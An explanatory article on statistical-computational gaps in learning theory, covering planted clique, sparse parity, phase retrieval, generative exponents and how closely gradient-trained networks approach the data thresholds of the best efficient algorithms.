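# Whether statistical-computational gaps matter for practical deep learning

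## What is a statistical-computational gap, and how could one matter for a neural network?

A statistical-computational gap is a range of data sizes in which a dataset contains enough information to determine an answer, but no known algorithm finds that answer in a reasonable time. The idea comes from statistics, computer science and statistical physics, where researchers study idealised problems in which a learner has to recover a pattern hidden in random data. With very little data, many patterns fit equally well, and no amount of computing can identify the true one. With somewhat more data, only the true pattern fits, but finding it may require trying far too many candidates to be practical.

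Statistical-computational gaps could matter for neural networks because training a network is itself an efficient algorithm. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly computes how the error on the training examples would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the error. This takes far less computation than exhaustive search. If no efficient algorithm can solve a learning problem, then gradient descent cannot solve it on any network of practical size, whatever the architecture. A network can also fail where a better algorithm succeeds, so the amount of data a given network needs to succeed under a given training method (its network threshold) may be well above the theoretical limits.

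### Two thresholds and three phases

The standard example is the planted clique problem. Take a million people and flip a coin for each pair to decide whether they are friends. Then pick k people at random and make them all friends with one another. The task is to find those k people from the list of friendships alone.

Some groups of mutual friends arise by chance. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) puts the largest of these at about 2 log₂ n among n people, which is about 40 for a million. No procedure can pick out a planted group smaller than that from the accidental ones. A search through small sets of people will find a larger one, but its running time is n raised to a multiple of log n. The best algorithms that run in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of n, need a group whose size is a fixed fraction of √n, which is hundreds of members for a million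 people.

| Phase | Size of the planted group among a million people | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | below about 40 | the data do not determine the answer |
| Hard | from about 40 to some hundreds | exhaustive search works, no known efficient algorithm does |
| Easy | larger still | an efficient algorithm works |

The same map applies to learning from examples, with the amount of data in place of the size of the group. The statistical threshold, which many papers call the information-theoretic threshold, is the amount of data below which no method succeeds, however much computing it uses. The computational threshold is the amount below which no known polynomial-time algorithm succeeds. The hard phase lies between the two thresholds, and its width is the statistical-computational gap. *High-dimensional inference* (2020), an account from statistical physics, describes this three-part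 picture as typical of a broad class of problems. Wein calls a problem "easy" if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it, however sophisticated the algorithm.

Mathematicians can prove that a task is impossible below the statistical threshold and that a particular algorithm works in the easy phase. In the hard phase, no efficient algorithm is known, but a better algorithm could move the border between the hard and easy phases and shrink the hard one.

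### The toy setting

In the versions that resemble machine learning, a fixed target function with hidden weights generates the labels. The experimenter picks the weights, draws each input as a list of d independent Gaussian numbers so that no direction in the input space is special (isotropic Gaussian inputs), and gives the learner n labelled examples. The learner must recover the weights or predict the labels of new inputs. If the label depends on the input only through one hidden direction, meaning one weighted sum of the d numbers, the target is a single-index model. If it depends on a few such directions, the target is a multi-index model. One artificial neuron is a single-index model and a small layer of neurons is a multi-index model, which is why deep learning theorists like these targets.

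Theorists then let d and n go to infinity together while holding the sample ratio n/d fixed. In this limit, random fluctuations average out, the error becomes a definite function of the ratio, and a change that would be steep but gradual at d = 100 becomes abrupt at an exact value of the ratio. The growing dimension is essential. Wein points out that the classical setting in statistics, where the number of unknowns stays fixed as the number of samples grows, tends not to produce gaps.

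Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved a formula for the lowest error that any learner can reach on a large family of single-index targets (the Bayes-optimal error), assuming the learner knows the form of the target but not its weights. They compared this error with that of approximate message passing (AMP), an iterative algorithm whose accuracy at each step theorists can predict exactly in the large-d limit. When the label is the sign of the weighted sum and every hidden weight is +1 or −1, perfect prediction is possible from a sample ratio of about 1.249, but AMP achieves it only from about 1.493. When the weights are instead drawn from a mixture of zeros and Gaussian values, the gap disappears, and AMP matches the optimal error, which falls smoothly, at every ratio. Whether high-dimensional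 learning has a gap therefore depends on the target.

### Sparse parity

Suppose that each input is a string of 50 random bits. The label is 1 if an odd number of six particular bits are on, and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse parity problem. The learner doesn't know the positions of the six bits, and there are 15,890,700 ways to choose them.

Each label gives the learner at most one bit of information, so it can at best halve the list of candidates, and the learner needs about 24 examples to identify the right one (2²⁴ is 16,777,216). A wrong candidate matches each label with probability one half, so after 30 examples the chance that at least one wrong candidate still fits them all is about 1.5 per cent.

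Finding the six positions is a different matter, because the problem gives no partial credit. A guess with five of the six positions right predicts the labels no better than a coin toss, so a search gets no hint that it is close. At 50 bits a laptop can simply try all sixteen million subsets. With 1,000 bits, of which six still matter, the learner needs about 51 examples, but the number of candidates rises to about 1.4 × 10¹⁵. The data requirement grows like the logarithm of d, and the search grows like d⁶. (Strictly speaking d⁶ is a polynomial, so the formal hard phase appears only when the number of relevant bits grows along with d. For anyone paying for the computer time, d⁶ is bad enough.)

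When the labels are noise-free, Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way of solving simultaneous equations, can find the parity quickly. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, with one unknown per position for whether that position counts. About 50 examples, usually a few more, give enough equations, and solving them takes on the order of 125,000 steps.

If each label is flipped with probability 10 per cent, the information requirement only about doubles, to roughly 45 examples, because each label still carries about half a bit. Noise is a far bigger problem for elimination, which adds equations to one another, so a single wrong label spoils the result. The chance that 50 labels are all correct is about one in 194. Drawing fresh batches until one has no wrong labels is still feasible at 50 bits, but at 1,000 bits the chance of drawing such a batch is below 10⁻⁴⁵.

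Methods that tolerate noise mostly work by averaging, and theorists model them as statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm can access the data only through noisy averages. It specifies a function of one example and receives that function's mean over the dataset, with an error about as large as ordinary sampling error. Noisy gradient descent fits this model because a gradient is an average over examples.

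On the 50-bit parity, these averages contain almost no signal. Different parities are uncorrelated, so a query that responds equally to all 15,890,700 candidates can have a correlation of at most about 1/3,986 with each, which is one over the square root of their number. Sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, so detecting a correlation that small takes about 16 million examples. The other option is a separate query for every candidate, which is exhaustive search again.

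### Phase retrieval

In noiseless phase retrieval, the label is the square of a hidden weighted sum of the inputs, so the learner can work out the sum's size but not its sign. The name comes from optics and crystallography, where detectors often record a wave's amplitude but not its phase.

How much data the task needs depends on what counts as success. Weak recovery means finding the hidden direction better than chance, by an amount that does not vanish as d grows. It has no gap, because AMP achieves it at a sample ratio of 1/2, where it first becomes possible. Exact recovery becomes possible in principle at a ratio of 1, but Barbier and colleagues found that AMP reaches it at about 1.128. *Phase retrieval in high dimensions* (Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) lists the same three thresholds as 0.5, 1 and about 1.12. For d = 1,000, that means 500 examples for weak recovery, 1,000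 for exact recovery in principle, and about 1,130 for exact recovery with AMP.

Chen, Shen and Xu (2026), in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval*, worked out how these numbers arise when AMP starts from a random guess. Each round of AMP projects the inputs onto the current guess, compares the projections with the labels, uses the mismatches to form a new guess, and subtracts a correction term that removes feedback from earlier rounds. A random guess has an overlap with the truth of order 1/√d. Early on, each round multiplies that overlap by about √(2 × sample ratio), plus some random noise. This factor equals one at a ratio of 1/2, which is the threshold. At a ratio of 0.4 the factor is 0.89, and the overlap stays small. At 0.6 it is 1.10, and the overlap becomes substantial after a number of rounds proportional to log n.

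Between 1/2 and 1.13, the guess settles on a partial answer. Just below 1.13, it stalls at a cosine of about 0.92 with the true direction, where 1 would be perfect. Just above 1.13, that stopping point no longer exists and the guess converges to the true direction, so a few extra examples produce a jump in the final accuracy.

An efficient algorithm can work between 1 and 1.13 if the labels are noiseless. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) shows that lattice reduction, which finds hidden integer relations between numbers, recovers the direction from d + 1 noiseless examples in polynomial time. This closes the gap, since at d = 1,000 it takes only 1,001 examples. Like Gaussian elimination, though, the method is very sensitive to noise. For a closely related target, the cosine of a weighted sum, the paper's guarantee covers label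 errors only up to roughly exp(−d³). At d = 1,000, that means labels correct to hundreds of millions of decimal places. Nobody has data like that, so AMP remains the sensible benchmark for efficient learning that has to tolerate some noise.

### Gaps in a power of d, gaps in a constant

| | d = 50 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-bit parity, examples needed in principle | about 24 | about 51 |
| Six-bit parity, candidates to search | 15,890,700 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
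| Phase retrieval, examples needed in principle | about 50 | about 1,000 |
| Phase retrieval, examples AMP needs | about 56 | about 1,130 |

The two problems show gaps of very different sizes. In phase retrieval, 13 per cent more data carries AMP across the whole hard phase at every dimension, so the gap is a constant factor. With noisy parities, the gap between the amount of data that determines the answer and the amount an averaging method needs grows like a power of d, so no fixed percentage of extra data closes it. A practitioner could easily overlook a constant-factor gap, since few people know to within 13 per cent how much data their task needs, but a gap that grows like a power of d would be hard to miss, if real tasks contain any.

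The constants also depend on the inputs. Maillard and colleagues replaced the independent Gaussian inputs with a data matrix whose columns are exactly orthogonal. Exact recovery is still possible in principle at a ratio of 1, but their best efficient algorithm does no better than chance until 1.5 and recovers the signal fully only at about 1.584. For complex-valued Gaussian inputs the gap nearly vanishes, with exact recovery possible in principle at 2 and by the efficient algorithm at about 2.027. Real data are neither Gaussian nor orthogonal, so there is little reason to expect these exact thresholds to carry over.

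### What the hardness claims rest on

Nobody has proved that any hard phase is hard for all efficient algorithms. For planted clique, such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the central open question of complexity theory, because a polynomial-time algorithm for finding cliques would exist if they were equal. The evidence for hardness is therefore indirect, and the lecture notes *Computational complexity of deep learning* (Barak, Carrell and Favero, 2024) refer to "proxies" for hardness.

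Much of the evidence consists of proofs that a restricted class of algorithms fails. Wein's survey covers algorithms that compute a low-degree polynomial of the data, such as a count of the triangles in a network of friends. These provably fail on planted cliques much smaller than √n, and they capture most of the good tools known for such problems. Statistical query lower bounds also apply to a restricted class of algorithms and need no unproved assumption. Chen and colleagues cite proofs that AMP is optimal, in several estimation problems, among broad classes of first-order methods at any fixed number of iterations. Barbier and colleagues leaned towards the stronger conjecture that no efficient algorithm beats AMP in the hard phase. The lattice method is a counterexample for noiseless phase retrieval, and Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, still list the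 optimality of AMP among efficient algorithms as an open question.

Considering only a restricted class of algorithms can also make a problem look harder than it is. Maleki and colleagues give the example of finding a hidden direction in a noisy four-way array of numbers with p entries per side. In the symmetric version, statistical query algorithms that make a polynomial number of queries need about p³ samples, while an efficient method that computes eigenvectors needs about p². At p = 100, that is about a million samples compared with ten thousand.

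The other main kind of evidence is a reduction, a proof that an efficient algorithm for the problem at hand would also solve another problem that experts believe is hard. Song and colleagues give a reduction for learning the cosine of a weighted sum. The cosine oscillates so fast that at d = 1,000 it completes at least 63 cycles per standard deviation of the sum. A network with one hidden layer of moderate width can approximate this function well, and the number of examples needed to determine it grows only slightly faster than d. Yet any polynomial-time algorithm that learned it even slightly better than chance under small label noise would yield a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems whose presumed difficulty protects modern encryption. So training can fail even when the network is large enough to represent the function and there are enough examples to determine it.

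Song and colleagues note that statistical query bounds do not strictly cover stochastic gradient descent, the usual variant of gradient descent that processes a few examples at a time, because it can in principle exploit individual examples. This leaves open whether ordinary training ever benefits from doing so. The bounds are still the best available guide to what methods that rely on averages over the data can do.

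### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, an algorithm from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the best-known hardness assumptions in computer science. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a logical formula made of three-variable clauses. It held that every algorithm for this task needs time 2 to the power cn, for some fixed c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes the algorithm, which comes with a machine-checked proof. The exponent is now n multiplied by a factor of order log log n / √(log n). That factor shrinks to zero extremely slowly, and the running time is still far above any polynomial.

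Other assumptions were refuted within weeks. In *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, Fischer (2026) refuted a conjecture about finding cliques in hypergraphs, almost entirely with AI. The paper also lists two other refuted assumptions, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and one about shortest paths. Every refutation relied on algebraic algorithms.

The direct effect on statistical-computational gaps is small. The refuted hypothesis was about worst-case formulas, whereas the gaps concern typical random instances, whose hardness never followed from it. The refutation does undermine some conditional results, such as the one that finding a clique of size k in an arbitrary n-vertex graph requires time n to a power proportional to k. The statistical query and low-degree bounds still hold because they were proved without assuming the hypothesis.

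The planted clique conjecture, roughly that no polynomial-time algorithm finds planted groups much smaller than √n, is also intact. In *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, Kunisky and Mao (2026) lowered the smallest group that a fast algorithm can find from about 0.61√n to about 0.33√n. Among a million people, that is a drop from about 607 members to 332, while the statistical threshold is near 40. Slower polynomial-time algorithms can find smaller groups, but still only down to a fixed fraction of √n. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) built a public-key encryption scheme whose security relies on a strong form of the conjecture and on another conjecture about noisy systems of linear equations, a relative of the noisy parity problem.

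Some loss of confidence is still reasonable. Part of the case for every hardness conjecture is that clever people have tried for decades to refute it and failed, and that is weaker evidence after the autumn of 2026. Gaussian elimination and lattice reduction, the algorithms that closed gaps in the toy problems, are also algebraic, and further surprises would most likely come from algebraic algorithms. Those surprises would matter less for neural networks, because gradient training does not do that kind of algebra on its data.

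### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that statistical-computational gaps matter for deep learning may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- Real tasks have hard phases. On this claim, images, text or protein sequences contain patterns that the available data determine and that no efficient method can find. It is about the data and would hold whether or not anyone used neural networks.
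- Trained networks meet the thresholds. Here the claim is that a network trained by gradient descent starts to succeed at about the amount of data where the best efficient algorithms do. It could be true in the toy models, for example for a single neuron learning phase retrieval, while real data contain no hard phase at all.
- Thresholds explain capability jumps. Language models sometimes appear to acquire a skill abruptly as they grow, and networks trained on parities do go from chance to near-perfect accuracy quite suddenly. The claim is that the jumps in large models have the same cause. That requires real tasks with sharp thresholds, and it also requires that the abruptness not come from something simpler, such as the way the evaluators score the skill.

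## As the input dimension grows, do networks need more data than the best efficient algorithms?

Theorists compare a trained network with the best efficient algorithm mainly by how fast the number of examples each needs grows with the input dimension d. If the network needs about d² examples and the algorithm about d, at d = 1,000 the network needs about a million examples and the algorithm about a thousand.

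For single-index targets with isotropic Gaussian inputs, early results suggested that gradient descent often needs d², d³ or more samples, where d is the input dimension. Later work traced most of that requirement to using each training example only once. A few targets still require many samples with every known efficient method, and heavy label noise makes some of the others require many samples again.

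### Why one-pass gradient descent starts slowly

One-pass stochastic gradient descent takes one step on each example and then discards it. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) works out how many examples it needs to find a hidden direction. When a single neuron has to learn a single-index target, we can measure its progress by the overlap, the cosine of the angle between the neuron's weights and the hidden direction. As with AMP, a random start gives an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.03 at d = 1,000.

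From there, how strongly the gradient pulls the weights towards the hidden direction depends on the shape of the target. The label is some function of the hidden weighted sum, which we call z. Any reasonable function of z is a combination of Hermite polynomials, a standard family that begins with z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. For Gaussian inputs, these polynomials are uncorrelated. If we apply the polynomial of order k to two different weighted sums, the correlation between the results is the overlap of the two directions raised to the power k.

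The information exponent k is the order of the lowest non-constant term in the target's Hermite expansion. That term dominates early in training because the initial overlap is small, about 0.03 at d = 1,000, and its higher powers are much smaller. The gradient is the derivative of the correlation, so its component toward the target direction is proportional to the overlap to the power k − 1. At d = 1,000, that power is about 1 for k = 1, 0.03 for k = 2 and 0.001 for k = 3.

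Similar-looking targets can have very different information exponents. The function z³ has information exponent 1 because its Hermite expansion, (z³ − 3z) + 3z, contains the first-order term 3z. Removing that term leaves the third Hermite polynomial, z³ − 3z, which has information exponent 3.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that one-pass training needs about d examples when k = 1, about d log d when k = 2, and about d^(k−1) when k is 3 or more, up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that training cannot start making progress with substantially fewer.

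The d² examples needed for k = 3 come from a limit on the learning rate. Each input has length about √d and points in an almost random direction, so every step also moves the weights sideways. After the weights are rescaled to unit length, this movement shrinks the overlap m by an amount of order γ²dm, where γ is the learning rate. The useful part of the step raises m by an amount of order γm², so progress requires γ to be below about m/d. With m = 1/√d and d = 1,000, that limit is about 1/32,000. Each example then raises the overlap by roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸, so doubling the initial overlap of 0.03 takes about a million examples.

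The pull strengthens as the overlap grows, so once the overlap reaches a fixed size, the rest of the descent needs only on the order of d examples. The initial search therefore uses nearly all of the million examples.

This kind of training usually minimises the squared loss, which seemed to make some extra data unavoidable. The label appears in the gradient of this loss only multiplied by a function of the input, so an averaged gradient measures the correlation between the label and that function. Theorists call this a correlational query. Algorithms restricted to such queries need about d^(k/2) examples unless they make exponentially many queries, and smoothing the loss reduces the requirement to about that number. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, that is about 32,000 examples, far fewer than a million but still 32 times d. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz conjectured in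 2023 that gradient descent on the squared loss could do no better even if it reused its data.

### Transforming the labels

The third Hermite polynomial needs so much data because of the restriction to correlations. If the labels are y = z³ − 3z without noise, the average of y times z is E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0. Examples with |z| above √3 push the estimate towards the hidden direction, the others push it away, and the two effects cancel.

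The labels reveal which inputs have a large component z along the hidden direction, because z³ − 3z exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2 and falls below −2 only when z is below −2. An algorithm can therefore keep the examples whose labels are larger than 2 in absolute value, flip the sign of each input that has a negative label, and average the results. About 4.5 per cent of Gaussian values lie more than two standard deviations from zero, so 1,000 examples leave about 45. Their average has a component of about 2.4 along the hidden direction and random noise of length about 4.7 in the other directions, which gives an overlap of about 0.45. One-pass training needs around a million examples to make any progress.

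*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) turns this trick into a general measure of difficulty, the generative exponent. A target's generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can give it. It is 1 for odd Hermite polynomials, including the third, 2 for even ones, and at most 2 for any polynomial. It can be small even when the information exponent is infinite. For example, if the label is z multiplied by independent Gaussian noise, the average label is zero for every input, so correlations between labels and inputs carry no information about the target. Squaring the labels turns the task into noisy phase retrieval, which has generative exponent 2.

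Damian and colleagues proved that when the generative exponent k* is 2 or more, statistical query algorithms need about d^(k*/2) examples, where d is the input dimension. Algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data need the same number, and the paper gives an efficient algorithm that succeeds with that many. Exhaustive search needs only about d examples, so for these targets a gap that widens with d appears only when k* is above 2.

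### Reusing a batch transforms the labels

Ordinary gradient descent has no step that squares or thresholds the labels, but it can do the equivalent by taking two steps on the same examples.

The first gradient step on an example with input x and label y adds η · y · σ′(w·x) · x to a neuron's weights w, where η is the learning rate and σ′ is the slope of the activation function σ. If the second step uses the same example, the neuron's weighted sum w·x has changed by η · y · σ′(w·x) times the squared length of x, which is about the input dimension d. With η around 1/d, this change is about as large as the label. The second gradient multiplies y by the slope at the new weighted sum, so it contains terms in y² and y³ as well as y. When the target is the third Hermite polynomial, squaring the labels lowers the information exponent to 2 and cubing them lowers it to 1.

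A fresh example's dot product with the old input is only about √d, so the shift is about 0.03 at d = 1,000 and is unrelated to the new label.

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a single neuron with 5,000 inputs and batches of 15,000 examples. With the third Hermite polynomial as the target, two steps on one batch gave the weights a clear overlap with the hidden direction. Training on a fresh batch at every step learned nothing, even though it used more data in total. The paper also proves a theorem that covers targets with several hidden directions. With a number of examples proportional to d, two steps on the same batch find every direction along which the input correlates linearly with some polynomial transformation of the labels. This result disproves the 2023 conjecture.

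Both methods failed to learn the fourth Hermite polynomial in the same experiment. It is an even function, so z and −z give the same label and no transformation of the labels can favour one sign over the other. Dandi and colleagues proved that gradient descent with batches proportional to d cannot learn such a target in any fixed number of steps. This is a limit on training time, and a few more passes over more data are enough to learn the target.

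Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, proved that a two-layer network trained with reused batches learns any single-index polynomial from about d examples times a power of log d. The guarantee covers the final test error as well as finding the direction. For targets with a generative exponent k* above 2, the requirement is about d^(k*−1) examples. This is the earlier one-pass formula with the generative exponent in place of the information exponent.

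The proof uses a somewhat artificial procedure that trains the first layer before the second, gives the neurons randomised polynomial activations, and blends each new set of weights with the previous one. Lee and colleagues also ran a more ordinary experiment on the third Hermite polynomial, with 1,024 standard ReLU neurons and the squared loss. Running 16,384 steps on one fixed dataset gave low test error once the number of examples was roughly proportional to d, while one-pass training in batches of eight failed to find the direction even with on the order of d² examples. So the advantage of reusing data doesn't depend on the artificial procedure, at least for this target.

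Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) showed in *From Information to Generative Exponent* that reusing a batch helps only if the learning rate for the first of the two steps is large enough. At a rate around 1/d, the number of samples needed follows the generative exponent. At a much smaller rate, the terms in y² and y³ become negligible, and the network needs as many samples as in one-pass training.

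The same paper describes a procedure that gets the benefit in a single pass over the data. On each example, it updates the output weight with learning rate η, then uses the new value to update the hidden weights, which puts y² into the update. For the third Hermite polynomial, the procedure needs about d² or d/η² examples, whichever is smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. At d = 1,000, that is a million examples for any η below about 0.03, around 100,000 at η = 0.1, and around 1,000 when η is close to 1. In a simulation at d = 50, the number of examples needed stayed flat at small η and then fell in proportion to 1/η², as predicted.

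It is unsettled whether gradient flow also escapes the information exponent. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and on a fixed dataset it reuses every example constantly. Dandi and colleagues expected it to escape, but Tsiolis and colleagues point out that the best guarantees known for it still depend on the information exponent. Those guarantees are upper bounds, so gradient flow may do better than anyone has proved.

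### Which targets stay hard

Damian and colleagues constructed smooth targets with every possible generative exponent. One example, z² · exp(−z²), has exponent 4. At d = 1,000, learning it takes about a million examples with the best known efficient method and about a thousand in principle, again up to constants.

This target is hard because the average of z² given the label is exactly 1 for every label, the same as its average over all examples. No transformation of the labels can therefore produce a second-order signal. For example, a label of 0.1 means that z² is either about 0.11, with probability 74 per cent, or about 3.58, with probability 26 per cent, which gives an average of 1. This equality is a coincidence. If we change the target to z² · exp(−0.9z²), it no longer holds and the generative exponent drops to 2.

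Extra computation can make up for some of the missing data on such a target, but the amount needed grows very quickly. For exponent 4, the low-degree bound is about d²/D examples for polynomials of degree D, and computing those polynomials takes about d^D steps. At d = 1,000, cutting a million examples to 100,000 would need a degree of about ten, and about 10³⁰ steps.

Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions*, gave a broader reason to think such coincidences are rare. They shifted the average of the inputs away from zero at random, so that the label depends on z + μ, where μ is a random number. For the third Hermite polynomial, this adds a first-order term 3μ²z to the target. They proved that for a broad class of single-index targets, the shift almost always creates a first-order term of substantial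 size. About d log² d examples are then enough for a training procedure that exploits the shift. The shift is sizeable, at about one standard deviation per input coordinate, but there is no special reason for real measurements to be centred exactly where a target's low-order terms cancel. Subtracting the average from the inputs doesn't restore the difficulty, because the labels still depend on the shifted sum.

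Parities are the main natural exception, because their labels take only two values. Any transformation of a two-valued label amounts to rescaling it and adding a constant, so it can't change the lowest-order term. A parity with balanced random input bits therefore stays exactly as hard as its correlations suggest, and reusing batches doesn't help in the way it does for polynomials. (Structure in the inputs, or in the target, can make parities much easier.)

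### Heavy noise brings gaps back

So far, gaps that grow with d seem to be a concern for parities and a few contrived functions. In *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) found a more ordinary source of difficulty: targets that are even functions with generative exponent 2, for which the data needed grows only in proportion to d.

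In their model, the label is a signal σ(z) plus Gaussian noise, and λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The noise sensitivity exponent is the smallest positive integer β for which σ(z)^β has a second-order Hermite term. It is 1 for z² and every other even function with a second-order term. The fourth Hermite polynomial has no such term, but its square does, so its exponent is 2. Most remaining even functions also have exponent 2, including every such polynomial of degree below 20. Higher exponents occur only when σ is finely tuned.

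As the signal-to-noise ratio λ falls towards zero, the statistical threshold grows like 1/λ, whatever the exponent, while the AMP threshold grows like 1/λ^β. For the fourth Hermite polynomial, once noise dominates, reducing λ tenfold raises the statistical threshold about tenfold and the AMP threshold about a hundredfold.

This happens because noise weakens the signal that label transformations recover. When the labels are clean, squaring or thresholding them recovers whatever the raw correlations miss. When the signal is weak, a term involving its β-th power has strength proportional to λ^(β/2), so detecting that term takes a number of examples proportional to 1/λ^β. Exhaustive search doesn't need the extra examples because it compares the labels with the complete prediction of each candidate direction.

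This mechanism seems more relevant to practice than the functions with high generative exponents, because symmetric targets and noisy labels are both common. The gap it creates doesn't widen with d, however. It also depends on the noise being strong, and the result describes a limit in which the signal-to-noise ratio goes to zero. Defilippis and colleagues worked with Gaussian inputs and measured efficient learning by AMP, the best first-order method. They expect the scalings to survive for many other input distributions but have not proved it. (For targets made of many features of decreasing strength, the same exponent also changes how fast the error falls with more data.)

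### Is gradient training a statistical query algorithm?

The lower bound of d^(k*/2) examples applies to statistical query algorithms, so its relevance to neural networks depends on how closely gradient training resembles such an algorithm.

The narrower description, in which training uses only correlations between the label and functions of the input, is wrong for ordinary training. It holds for the averaged gradient of the squared loss at fixed weights. But the batch-reuse results show that it fails once the weights depend on the labels of the examples used for the next gradient. The updates then contain averages of more general functions of both the input and the label, which a statistical query algorithm can also use.

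Whether gradient training can learn more than statistical-query algorithms depends on the batch size and the precision of the gradients. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) studies gradients whose entries are kept between −1 and 1 and rounded to multiples of some precision ρ. If the batch size is well above log(d)/ρ², the sampling error in the average is smaller than the rounding, and the gradient contains no more information than a statistical query would return. If the batch size is below 1/(8ρ), a single example can shift the average by more than the rounding hides, so training can in principle extract individual examples and imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including those that do algebra on the data.

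With precision ρ at about one thousandth, the effect of a single example can still be detected in batches of up to roughly 120. The equivalence with statistical queries needs batches of well over several million examples at d = 1,000. Practical training usually uses precision finer than one thousandth, so it often falls outside the regime where the equivalence has been proved.

Networks can imitate any algorithm in principle, but the construction needs purpose-built memory and computation modules and carefully chosen starting weights, so it is weak evidence about ordinary networks. In *On the non-universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Boix-Adserà proved a limit for standard fully connected networks with Gaussian starting weights. In their example, the input is a string of d entries, each +1 or −1, and the label is the sum of the entries modulo 8, plus noise. Stochastic gradient descent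 on these networks cannot learn this in polynomial time if learning noisy parities is as hard as cryptographers believe.

The proof uses the symmetry of random Gaussian weights, which are equally likely to be positive or negative. Flipping the signs of some input coordinates across the whole dataset therefore makes no difference to how well training works. So a network that could learn the sum modulo 8 could also learn it with an unknown set of signs flipped, which is hard under the cryptographic assumption. Random initialisation matters because a hand-designed network could contain the answer from the start.

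The known ways round statistical query bounds either use special architectures or, like lattice reduction, do algebra on nearly noise-free data.

### Which barriers remain

The table gives the approximate number of examples needed at d = 1,000, with noise-free or mildly noisy labels. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Target | One-pass gradient descent | Gradient descent with reused batches | Best known efficient method that tolerates noise | In principle |
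|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| z² · exp(−z²) | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |

On the polynomials, networks do not need a higher power of d than the best efficient algorithms, as long as training reuses data with a large enough learning rate. The million and the billion in the one-pass column came from the training recipe and disappear when it changes. On the last target, the network needs about a thousand times more data than the best efficient method. Part of that gap also comes from the recipe, since Tsiolis and colleagues cite a variant that reaches the best efficient rate by averaging gradients over slightly perturbed weights. The remaining factor of a thousand, between the efficient methods and the statistical threshold, affects every known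 efficient method that tolerates noise. The same is true of the gaps for parities and, when the noise is heavy, for even targets without a second-order term.

These results compare powers of d, so they leave out constant factors that could be large. In Lee and colleagues' guarantee, the constant grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial. A network could match the best algorithm's scaling and still need many times more data at any dimension used in practice.

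## How close do trained networks come to the exact threshold?

When gradient descent and the best efficient algorithm both need a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d, theorists can compare the exact ratio of examples to d at which each starts to work. On phase retrieval, a single neuron needs about twelve times as many examples as the best efficient algorithm. A small generative network learning the main directions of variation in unlabelled data needs almost no more examples than the best efficient algorithm.

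### One neuron on phase retrieval

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) trained one neuron on noiseless phase retrieval, where the label is the square of a hidden weighted sum. The neuron used the GeLU activation, a smoothed ReLU. They ran gradient descent from a random direction for at most 1,000 steps, using the whole dataset at every step. They counted a run as a success if the final cosine between the neuron's weights and the hidden direction was at least 0.5. They tried dimensions of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, with 60 runs at each sample ratio.

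The success rate rose from near zero to near one around a ratio of 6, and the theory had predicted about 6.0. The network's threshold is twelve times the ratio of 1/2 at which AMP achieves weak recovery.

The neuron did much better from a spectral initialisation, which computes a starting direction from the data. This method forms a d × d matrix from the products of all pairs of entries in each input, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the label, and sums the results over all examples. The starting direction is the leading eigenvector of the sum, the direction along which the weighted data vary most. In phase retrieval, inputs with large labels vary more along the hidden direction, so giving them more weight makes that direction stand out. With the best weights, this method alone achieves weak recovery from a ratio of 1/2.

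In Montanari and Wang's experiment, the spectral start cut the data requirement about fivefold. With enough data, it also places gradient descent in a region around the true direction where the loss is well behaved, so training needs only a constant number of steps, compared with around log n from a random start (Chen and Shen, 2025, *Learning single index model with gradient descent*).

| Method | Sample ratio | Examples at d = 1,000 |
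|---|---|---|
| AMP, weak recovery | 0.5 | 500 |
| AMP, exact recovery | about 1.13 | about 1,130 |
| One GeLU neuron, spectral start | about 1.2 | about 1,200 |
| Five GeLU neurons, random start | about 3.5 | about 3,500 |
| One neuron with a nearly quadratic activation, random start | about 3.6 | about 3,600 |
| One GeLU neuron, random start | about 6.0 | about 6,000 |

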